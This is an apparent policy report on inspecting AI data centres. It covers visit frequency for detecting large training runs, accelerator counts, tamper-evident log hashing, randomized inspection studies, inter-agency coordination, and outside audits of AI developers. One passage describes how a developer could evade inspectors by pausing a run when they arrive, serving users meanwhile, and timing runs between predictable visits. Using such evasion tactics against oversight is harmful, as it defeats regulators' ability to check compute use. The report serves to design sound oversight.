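Inspectors would need to visit a site about 47 times a year to have a 95% chance of arriving during the 23-day run. The gassiest US mines already get spot inspections about that often. But visiting 200 sites that often, at 20 inspector-days per visit, would take about 1,250 inspectors, roughly twice as many as federal OSHA has.

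Splitting a training run between sites does not change these odds. If a developer uses four identical sites instead of one, the run takes about a quarter as long, but inspectors have four places where they might find it.

If the accelerators at a site become twice as fast, a training run of 10^26 operations takes half the time, and the agency needs twice as many visits to have the same chance of arriving during the run. A law that fixes both the compute threshold and the number of visits would therefore become weaker with each faster generation of chips.

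Evenly spaced visits would do slightly better against a developer who was not trying to avoid them, because no two visits could fall within the same run. With four a year, there would be about a 25% chance of a visit during the 23-day run. But a developer who worked out the pattern could start the day after an inspector left and finish more than two months before the next visit. Choosing a random date within each quarter would make visits less predictable, though after an early visit a developer would still know that the rest of the quarter was free of visits.

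All these figures are for an inspector arriving during a training run. Detecting the run is harder because the racks look just as busy when they are doing other work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can restart after a fault. A developer who wanted to hide a run could therefore stop it while the inspector was at the gate, switch the chips to answering users and resume training the next day.

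A resident inspector would be at the site for every run but would face the same difficulty. Living nearby would let the inspector read the job records every day and get to know the technicians, who might mention something odd, but the developer would have to grant much more access than a quarterly visitor needs.

### Why chip counts can wait and training checks cannot

An accelerator that goes missing usually stays missing, so an inspector can still discover the loss months later. The safe interval between counts depends on what someone could do with missing accelerators before the next count.

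At the example site's speed, one accelerator performs about 6.3 × 10^22 operations a year. A run of 10^26 operations in a year would need about 1,600 accelerators, which is more than 3% of those at the site. By the sampling formula for counting accelerators, fewer than 100 random checks would give a 95% chance of noticing that this many were missing. An annual count is therefore enough for a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

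The EU's threshold of 10^25 is more demanding, because about 160 missing accelerators could reach it in a year. Detecting that shortfall would take about 940 checks. If the inspector counted twice a year, each visit would need to detect a loss of 320, which would take about 470 checks. The total work would be about the same, but the inspector would discover the loss sooner.

Export-control officers have another reason to prefer short intervals. Inspectors who find chips missing still have to recover them, and if they visit only in December, a smuggler who took the chips in January has had months to move them. Companies could also move accelerators between sites so that inspectors counted the same ones twice. Inspectors would detect this by visiting both sites on the same day or comparing serial numbers.

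An inspector can check a finished training run only from records. If the company keeps its job logs, electricity readings and any memory snapshots, an inspector who comes in December can examine a run that ended in March. Inspectors then don't need to arrive during a run, and a yearly visit can cover the whole year.

The company has to keep its records for longer than the average gap between visits. If visits come at random about once a year, any particular gap has a 37% chance of lasting more than a year, a 5% chance of lasting more than three years, and a less than 1% chance of lasting more than five. The five-year rule in the Chirisa air permit would therefore also suit computing logs.

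The records must also be hard to change. The company could, for example, send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The regulator cannot work out the contents of the log from the code. At the next visit, the inspector recalculates the codes to check whether the company has changed any of the logs since it sent the codes.

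Daily codes would not reveal a log that was false from the start, so the inspector would still need outside records. But the codes would at least force a dishonest developer to invent a consistent story during the run. With only a yearly visit and no codes, the developer would have months to alter the logs.

### Experiments on inspections

Researchers have run good experiments on how inspections affect companies, though none at an AI data centre. Ordinary inspection data can mislead because inspectors tend to visit sites where something has just gone wrong. Injuries often fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple comparison can overstate the inspection's effect.

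*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by using a California programme that chose workplaces in dangerous industries at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, pairing them by industry, region and number of employees. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period studied. He also reported no detectable damage to jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

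The researchers took injury figures from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that OSHA requires. Inspectors often find that these logs are incomplete and tell the employer to improve them, so injuries can appear to rise after a visit. Similarly, if inspections made AI developers log more of their training runs, an increase in declared runs might only mean that the records had improved.

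*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies a larger, federal programme. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and where a local office could not visit all of them, software chose some at random. The paper's online appendix describes a sample of 16,141 listings, of which the software had assigned 6,977 to inspection. Inspectors came unannounced, but companies had some protection from repeated visits because OSHA normally took a workplace off the list if it had carried out a comprehensive safety inspection there in the previous two years, later three.

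Assigned visits often came late. Only 18% of the assigned workplaces had received a visit by the end of the calendar year in which OSHA issued the list, though it issued the list partway through that year. The share reached 73% a year later and then levelled off at 78%. An AI inspectorate with the same record would miss more than a fifth of its planned visits entirely.

On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funded the research, is more cautious. It points to the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which found a 4% fall over four years at the workplaces inspectors actually visited. That estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it is probably too low because inspectors later visited some of the comparison workplaces. We can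 be fairly confident that the inspections helped, but less confident in the 9% figure.

The researchers also asked whether OSHA had chosen the right workplaces. Its 2008 list, for instance, relied on injuries from 2006. They used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries and which would improve most after an inspection. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces likely to improve most, and nearly as many by choosing those likely to have the most injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), they acknowledge concerns about fairness and transparency, because it can be hard to explain why such a program picked a particular company. That would be a problem for an agency that had to show a judge that its choice of sites was reasonable.

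More visits do not always help much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of doubling its inspections. According to J-PAL's page of the same title, 481 highly polluting plants received extra inspections and 479 did not. The programme guaranteed each of the 481 a visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. Officials could not choose which of these plants got the added visits.

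The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than visits chosen by officials. When the regulator used its own judgement, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison of two groups. They also found that the regulator knew too little about what each plant was emitting, and that better monitoring would reduce pollution.

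### What carries over to AI data centres

The plants in these studies differ from the example site in important ways. The California workplaces had an average of 34 employees, and some may simply have learned from the inspector that a machine was dangerous. A large AI developer with its own engineers and lawyers has less to learn from a visit. If inspections changed its behaviour, it would probably be because it expected to be caught.

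Injuries and pollution also recur, so an inspector who misses one accident can still find the unguarded machine that caused it. But a single forbidden training run may end within weeks and leave the developer with a model it can keep. So the lasting effect of one visit in California is a poor reason to inspect AI sites only every five years.

With only 200 AI sites, a team of 27 could give each one a thorough visit every year. Choosing which sites to visit therefore matters less than it does for OSHA, which has to choose from millions of workplaces. Officials would still have to decide where to make extra visits and which records to examine closely. With no history of violations to train a program on, they would have to rely on simple warning signs, such as a sharp rise in electricity use, chips missing from the last count, or a new high-speed link between halls.

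Letting officials alone decide how often to visit each site would be risky, even though the Gujarat regulator chose well. A developer who knew the warning signs could avoid them, and one who attracted repeated visits could complain of harassment. The Mine Act's approach is a reasonable compromise, with a minimum number of visits for every site and published criteria for any extra ones. Some of the extra visits should still be random, so that even a site with no warning signs could get one.

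The Gujarat result is also a reason not to spend the whole budget on more visits. Better information about each plant would have helped the regulator, and AI inspectors would depend even more on records made between visits. Each year, an agency with 200 sites could plan to do two short chip counts at every site (five inspector-days each), examine every site's computing records once (20 inspector-days), and make 50 extra visits across all the sites (20 inspector-days each). This would take 7,000 inspector-days, or about 47 inspectors, about 13 of them for the counts. But if the law did not require companies to preserve their records, the yearly examination would have only a 3% chance of coinciding with a run of 10^26 operations at the example site.

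## How several regulators can avoid duplicate inspections

An inspection duplicates an earlier one if the earlier one covered the same thing over the same period and produced evidence good enough for the later inspector's legal purpose. At the example site, an air inspector reads a turbine's hour meter and a tax official reads the electricity meter. Both readings concern energy, but neither can replace the other. An export-control officer and an AI regulator who each count the accelerators in the same month are probably duplicating each other's work.

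A second count of the same accelerators may be a deliberate safeguard. Suppose each inspector fails to notice missing accelerators 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss them only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if both rely on the same false inventory, the second will usually repeat the first's mistake, and the chance that both miss them stays close to 20%. A repeat inspection is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence.

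Companies that complain about duplication may mean repeated visits, repeated requests for documents, or conflicting orders. Repeated visits take up the time of the staff who escort inspectors. Repeated requests for documents are a burden even if nobody visits, and regulators can solve this by sharing records. Conflicting orders are worse, because the company cannot obey both. For example, a fire official might want a server-hall door to open freely when a security inspector wants it locked. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave an example from online safety, where some laws require age checks but restrict the personal data needed to make them. Merging visits would not settle a conflict like that, because someone would still have to decide which order prevails.

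The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set the general standard in its 2014 principles on enforcement and inspections. Under these principles, governments should coordinate inspections, consolidate them where needed, and use information technology to share what inspectors find. Regulators should also concentrate on the greatest risks, so a government would not meet the standard just by making fewer visits.

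Philip Hampton, a businessman who reviewed British inspections for the Treasury, reported in 2005 that regulators were making about three million inspections a year. He recommended that no inspection should happen without a reason and that no business should have to give the same information twice. He also proposed merging 31 national regulators into seven, which the government did only in part. He forecast that better targeting could cut inspections by up to a third.

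### A lead agency

A lead agency plans all the inspections of a site and acts as the company's main contact. Britain's Primary Authority scheme, which began in 2009, similarly lets a company that operates in many council areas, such as a supermarket chain, form a legal partnership with one council. Other councils must then generally follow that council's inspection plan and must notify it before taking most enforcement action. The lead council can block action that conflicts with advice it has already given.

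Having one lead council deals well with conflicting orders, but that council's mistakes can spread across the country. Peterborough's council was the primary authority for Whirlpool, some of whose tumble dryers had a fault that could start a fire. From late 2015, Whirlpool told owners they could keep using the dryers while waiting for a repair, as long as someone was there to watch. The consumer group Which? challenged the council's handling of the case in court. Whirlpool did not tell owners to unplug the dryers until February 2017, after Peterborough had stepped in.

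Councils in the scheme can charge the company for their work, which gives them a reason to keep the company happy. A lead agency for AI data centres should not get its budget from the companies it oversees. Other agencies should be able to act in an emergency without the lead agency's consent.

### Joint visits and shared registers

In a joint visit, inspectors from different regulators go to a site together but keep their separate powers. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires countries with several authorities responsible for major-hazard sites to coordinate those authorities' procedures. It also calls for combining inspections with those under other EU laws where appropriate.

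Dutch authorities coordinate inspections more closely than most. At major-hazard sites, environmental, labour and fire-safety inspectors work from a joint programme, visit together and write one report. The company receives one set of findings, and the inspectors have to settle any disagreement before they write the report.

Joint visits did not prevent trouble at Odfjell's oil and chemical storage terminal in the port of Rotterdam. The company shut the terminal down in July 2012 under pressure from the authorities. The Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, concluded in 2013 that regulators had known of serious safety problems for years without acting firmly enough. Better coordination of visits would not have been enough to fix this, just as more end-use checks would not have fixed BIS's slow follow-up.

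A shared register lets one agency see what another has already found. Dutch inspectorates have a system, Inspectieview, that retrieves records from each agency's own database when an inspector looks up a company. Leaving the records where they are makes it clearer who must correct an error and avoids creating one large collection that could be stolen. There is little evidence on how many inspections the system has prevented.

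No US register lists AI data centres together with their operators, tenants and past inspections. The pending bill on yearly reports to the EPA could supply a first list. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would count connected facilities together, and the EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. The example site uses 140 megawatts, well above the bill's 50-megawatt threshold. A full register would still need the tenant's name and the results of past inspections.

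### Accepting another inspector's result

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another's inspection in place of its own. The United States and the European Union do this for factories that make medicines. They first agreed to do so in 1998 but never fully carried out that agreement. From 2014, American and European officials observed and assessed each other's inspection systems. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised inspections by eight EU countries. By July 2019 it had recognised inspections by all 28.

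The FDA can now rely on a French inspection of a French factory and send its own staff to inspect a higher-risk factory instead. Each regulator can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it sees a reason to.

Congress gave the FDA the necessary powers in 2012, authorising it to rely on foreign inspections and to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. Without the power to share trade secrets, the FDA would have had to black out some of the most useful passages in the reports it sent to European officials.

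Five years of assessment is a long time in AI, but the agencies inspecting a data centre would not need to recognise all of each other's work. An AI regulator could accept a fire official's floor plan within weeks. Trusting another agency's examination of training records should take much longer, because few inspectors anywhere have examined such records.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one inspection serve several regulators. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States approve private auditing firms and check their work. A firm audits a manufacturer against the rules of every participating country where the manufacturer sells its devices. The firm visits every year in a three-year cycle and must alert the regulators within five working days if it finds a very serious problem.

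Thousands of manufacturing sites have joined, partly because Canada made the programme compulsory for most kinds of device from 2019. The FDA accepts the audits in place of its own routine inspections but still inspects sites itself for cause. The number of sites shows that regulators with different laws can share an audit, but not that one shared audit catches as many defects as five separate inspections would.

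The programme works because the regulators agreed on a common list of questions. The officials who would inspect an AI data centre have less in common. A fire inspector and an AI specialist could use the same floor plan, but training one person to do both jobs would make little sense.

### The explosion at West, Texas

The fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas, dealt with many agencies, but none of them properly checked its main hazard. On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out in a wooden building where the company stored ammonium nitrate fertiliser. About 30 tons of it exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260.

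The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, published its final report in January 2016. Each agency had a reason to look elsewhere:

- OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. It had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, but the rule allowed wooden bins, and its stricter programme for preventing chemical disasters did not cover the substance.
- The EPA required the company to plan for accidents with its tanks of ammonia, a different chemical. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list of substances that needed such a plan.
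- The Department of Homeland Security should have heard about the ammonium nitrate because of the risk of theft, but the company had not reported it.
- State officials had a form from the company declaring the ammonium nitrate, but did not have a duty to check that it was safe from fire.
- Neither Texas nor the county had a fire code that applied to the site.

The board did not establish what started the fire. Federal investigators later said someone had set it deliberately, but nobody has been convicted. Their finding does not weaken the board's criticism, because a fire from any cause could have reached the fertiliser.

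A shared register would have solved part of the problem, because Homeland Security could have compared its list with the state's forms and found a site that should have reported. But OSHA and the EPA also lacked adequate rules for the fertiliser, which more information would not have fixed.

President Obama's Executive Order 13650, issued in August 2013, directed federal agencies to share data and work more closely with state and local officials. It put Homeland Security, the EPA and the Labor Department in joint charge of a working group, and the agencies began comparing their lists to find companies that had reported to one agency but not another. The order also told them to review their rules, which was harder. The Chemical Safety Board urged the EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its accident-prevention programme, but the EPA's 2024 revision left it out. Homeland Security's chemical-security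 programme lost its legal authority in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

Before it cancels any visits, the lead agency at a data centre should list the site's hazards and the agency responsible for each. At the example site, the list would show the state air agency for the turbines and the fire service for the batteries, but no agency for large training runs. A government that started by removing duplicate inspections could miss this gap.

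### Federal and state audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would deal with overlap between federal and state rules for AI developers. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 July. By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond referral to two House committees. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

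Section 9 of the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could not enforce existing laws of this kind or pass new ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

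The bill's ban on state audit rules covers any check of a developer's risk management "by a person other than its developer", which could include a state inspector. A state could therefore struggle to make the developer at the example site show its training records to officials looking for catastrophic risks. Air permits, fire codes and electricity taxes would still apply, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. A rule requiring the landlord to keep meter readings would probably be allowed too, since the landlord does not build, train or own a model.

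The July version also contains several remedies already described. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and exceed set levels of revenue and AI spending would need a yearly independent audit. The same audit report would go to the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted in. In a document on the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) compared this kind of arrangement to the Clean Air Act, with a single standard and several enforcers. If the federal government sued over a violation that a state was already pursuing, the state's case on that violation would pause.

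The bill would also prevent some conflicting orders. Only the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and even the President would have to use that procedure.

The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the very largest developers would face two outside checks, the yearly audit and a report every six months from a licensed verifier. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, while the verifier would assess whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The checks are therefore not duplicates, although both firms would want many of the same documents.

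Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised version replaces the ban with a federal minimum, an approach usually called floor preemption. It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does, but keep those that protect people more. The full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

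The revision would leave more room for duplicate audits. If a state required the federal audit questions every six months instead of every year, it could call the rule more protective, while the developer could object that it was repeating the same audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Congress could avoid much of the argument by letting states set stricter standards but requiring them to accept any answers the federal audit had already produced. A state would then pay for, or require, only the extra work.

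### A year of inspections at the example site

Suppose Congress has created an AI office in the Commerce Department to check accelerators and training records, allowed export-control officers to inspect US sites, and assigned a federal security agency to check who can access the servers. Other inspectors already have their own reasons to visit these sites. The table compares a year in which each agency acts alone with one in which the AI office leads and all the agencies share a register. "Days" means inspector-days, and the figures are illustrative.

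| Month | Each agency alone | Days | Lead agency and shared register | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | State air agency: turbine and generator logs | 2 | No visit | 0 |
| February | Fire service: sprinklers, batteries, fuel tanks | 1 | Air agency and fire service together | 3 |
| March | Export-control office: large accelerator count | 16 | The same count, also used by the AI office | 16 |
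| April | State tax department: electricity meters | 1 | The same reading, also used by the energy department and AI office | 1 |
| May | AI office: small accelerator count | 5 | No visit | 0 |
| June | State energy department: electricity meters | 1 | No visit | 0 |
| July | OSHA: electrical safety, unannounced | 3 | The same visit, still separate and unannounced | 3 |
| August | Security agency: access to servers | 4 | No visit | 0 |
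| September | AI office: training records | 20 | AI office and security agency together | 24 |
| October | State air agency: turbine emissions test | 1 | The same visit | 1 |
| November | AI office: small accelerator count | 5 | The same count, also used by the export-control office | 5 |
| December | No visit | 0 | No visit | 0 |
| **Year** | **11 visits** | **59** | **7 visits** | **53** |

The number of visits falls by more than a third, but the inspectors' work falls by only about 10%. Joint visits disrupt the company somewhat less, but they don't remove any questions from the inspections. The only real duplicates in the table are one accelerator count and one meter reading.

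The March count takes longer because it has to satisfy the export-control office, which is stricter and could not use a small count in place of its large one. A small count takes five inspector-days, or 40 hours, including ten hours for its 300 checks. The export-control office's 2,900 checks take 97 hours. With the other 30 hours of work unchanged, the total is 127 hours, or about 16 inspector-days. The AI office can rely on the large count too.

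Sharing documents would save more. The landlord would file the floor plan once in a shared register and update it when the building changed, instead of sending it separately to the fire service, the security agency, the export-control office and the AI office. If the developer were large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could also ask the AI office for the findings of its September visit.

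The AI office could not impose this calendar alone, because the state air, tax and energy officials would have to agree to their dates. A state with two data centres might prefer to keep the old arrangement rather than add another committee.

OSHA inspections must stay separate from joint visits because federal law makes it a crime to give unauthorised advance notice of them, and workers may be less willing to talk in private if the inspector arrives with six other officials. Inspections prompted by a suspected problem must also stay separate, so that an air inspector who receives a report of black smoke does not have to wait for the next joint visit.

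Each official on a joint visit also needs a legal reason to be there. In Wilson v. Layne (1999), the US Supreme Court held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists into a home, because the journalists were not helping to carry out the warrant. By the same reasoning, the fire service's right to enter would not cover a security inspector who came to look at the servers.

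### Confidential information and the loss of surprise

Confidentiality laws could stop some of the exchanges in the table. Virginia, for example, makes it a crime for tax officials to disclose a taxpayer's information without legal authority. If the example site were in Virginia, the tax department might be unable to pass on the April meter reading. The landlord could instead file the reading directly in the register, or the state could change the law. Federal law similarly restricts data that agencies collect under a promise to use them only for statistics, so an AI regulator could not use those data as evidence against the company that supplied them.

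For routine requests, the Paperwork Reduction Act lets the White House budget office choose one federal agency to collect information on behalf of several. The office can also direct an agency to share what it has collected, unless another law forbids it. These powers do not extend to state agencies.

Agencies often don't need the full record. After the March count, the register could show that inspectors had checked 2,900 accelerators against the inventory and found none missing. The AI office could rely on that entry without seeing the serial numbers or the map of the racks. If it doubted the result, it could use whatever legal authority it had to ask the export-control office for the details.

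Coordination also makes inspections easier to predict. More people know about a joint visit in advance, and a company that has just had one may not expect another for a while. Officials who would look at the accelerators also visit less often, three times a year in the second calendar compared with four in the first. If those visits fell at random, the chance of one coinciding with a 12-day training run at the example site would drop from about 12% to 9%. That loss is small if the company has to preserve its records, but more serious if it does not.

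Agencies can limit the loss of surprise by keeping the inspection calendar to themselves and choosing the dates of accelerator counts at random. They should not promise a company a quiet period after a joint visit. An inspector with a specific concern should be able to visit the site immediately and tell the lead agency afterwards.

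## Existing inspectors, a new inspectorate or private auditors

A shared calendar of visits is only useful if at least one of the visiting inspectors understands AI computing. A government could train its existing inspectors, set up a new inspectorate, or make AI companies hire private auditors. Other industries have tried all three approaches, and each has gone wrong in at least one of them.

### The case for existing inspectors

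The argument for using existing inspectors is that they can start sooner, they cost less, courts have tested their powers, and AI data centres resemble the sites they already visit.

Existing inspectors can start sooner because they already have offices, vehicles and routines. A new body takes time to set up even when its staff come from an old one. The US government announced a separate bureau for offshore-drilling safety in May 2010, and the bureau opened in October 2011. However, a duty to check AI computing needs a new law whoever does the checking, and passing that law may take longer than hiring the staff. A specialist body can also start quickly if it doesn't need legal powers. In 2023, Britain took only months to set up a government team to evaluate AI models, because the team worked by agreement with the companies. Existing inspectors' head start is therefore most useful for jobs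 that need a right of entry but little knowledge of AI, such as counting accelerators.

Using existing inspectors would save less money than it appears to. Of the roughly 47 inspectors needed to cover 200 sites, only about 13 would count accelerators. Most of the others would examine computing records, and any institution would have to recruit people who can do that. Existing agencies also have no spare inspectors. If an OSHA inspector spends a week counting accelerators, a foundry or building site waits a week longer for its visit. Congress could avoid this delay by funding the extra posts. At $250,000 each, the 13 posts would cost about $3.3 million a year, which is small enough that cost should not determine who does the inspections.

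Courts have already ruled on OSHA's warrants and the EPA's aerial photographs, whereas a new inspectorate would have to defend its powers in court for the first time. But those rulings concern workplace hazards and pollution, and the Supreme Court ruled against OSHA in the vaccine case for going beyond its usual hazards. An existing agency with a new AI duty would therefore face some first cases too. Congress could give a new agency the same powers, but an existing one already has staff who know how to get an administrative warrant, take a statement and preserve evidence for a hearing.

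Inspecting an AI data centre is like inspecting other industrial sites, except when the inspector has to find out what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study of how often such readings would give a false alarm. The people who decide what to train may also work in an office hundreds of miles from the data centre. Supporters of using existing inspectors can reply that the meters and accelerators are inside the building, and that an inspector who checks only those needs to know little about training.

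That reply is sound, but it limits the case for existing inspectors to part of the job. Even for that part, the four premises don't address whether the agency has another mission that conflicts with the checks, or whether its inspectors know enough to question what a company tells them.

### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in US history. Inspectors from the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had visited the rig on 1 April and found no violations. MMS enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds, one of the largest sources of federal income other than taxes.

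*Deep Water* (2011), the report of a national commission appointed by President Obama, blamed the blowout mainly on mistakes by BP, which owned most of the well, and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. The commission also found that MMS's interest in revenue had competed with safety for years and that the agency lacked the expertise to oversee deep-water drilling. Some MMS inspectors had told reviewers that they relied on company staff to explain the technology at the sites they inspected. The crew misread a crucial test of whether the well was sealed. No federal rule required that test or explained how to do it, so an inspector could have enforced every rule and still missed the problem.

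MMS was also short of people, with about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

A separate safety agency would have removed the pressure to protect revenue. It would not have had better engineers unless Congress had paid enough to compete with oil companies for them, and someone would still have had to write the missing rule. Later events support this. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided MMS's work among three bodies, including the new safety bureau, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

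AI checks could create similar conflicts. The Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI technology, while its export-control bureau restricts some of them. A state that taxes data-centre electricity would lose revenue if its inspectors shut down a large site. An air-quality inspector who has to ask a technician what a rack of servers is doing would depend on the company much as the MMS inspectors did.

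### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of Boeing's 737 MAX is harder to explain as a case of mixed missions. In 1996, Congress had removed the agency's duty to promote air travel, and certifying aircraft was one of its specialities. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

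US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change.

In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these employees said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

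A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable to delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was effective and should continue with improvements. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it, and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

A new aviation agency would probably have had the same trouble, because it would have needed Boeing's engineers to explain Boeing's software. An AI inspectorate would depend on developers in the same way, because a developer's staff will nearly always know its training systems better than an official does. The regulator therefore needs enough specialists to notice when something important has changed since the last check. Using outside auditors helps only if they are more independent than Boeing's employees were.

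### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo and colleagues tested extra pollution inspections. Gujarat also requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, who knew they might lose the next year's work if a plant disliked their report.

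Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
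- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for dust and soot in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. In 2015 the state regulator began assigning auditors at random.

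The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because the repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney the next day, but rechecking a training run means giving another team access to the same confidential logs. Random assignment is also less useful when only a handful of organisations can do the work. A central fund would be easier to set up, and a regulator could still choose the auditor even if only three or four were available.

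### Outside checks on AI companies so far

Illinois has the first US state law that requires outside audits of leading AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York have similar laws on advanced models but do not require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

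The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Each developer must then hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on access for audits and publication of the results, but no right for officials to enter a data centre. Congress could override the law before the first audit if it passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

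California's AB 1405, a bill the state Assembly passed in 2025, would create a public register that AI auditors must join before carrying out audits required by state law. It would also let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The register could help companies and regulators avoid dishonest auditors, but it would not give auditors access to anything.

The White House accord of September 2026 is broader and weaker. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have their controls checked by an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The standards are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The accord does not name a common auditor or set a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the companies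 agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the board committees to first meet by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation in October (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September both said they would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. By mid-October Anthropic had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to many of its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design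 of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The concern with Accenture, a consulting firm, is its financial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies were already business partners, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its models. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, and the Gujarat results support their concern.

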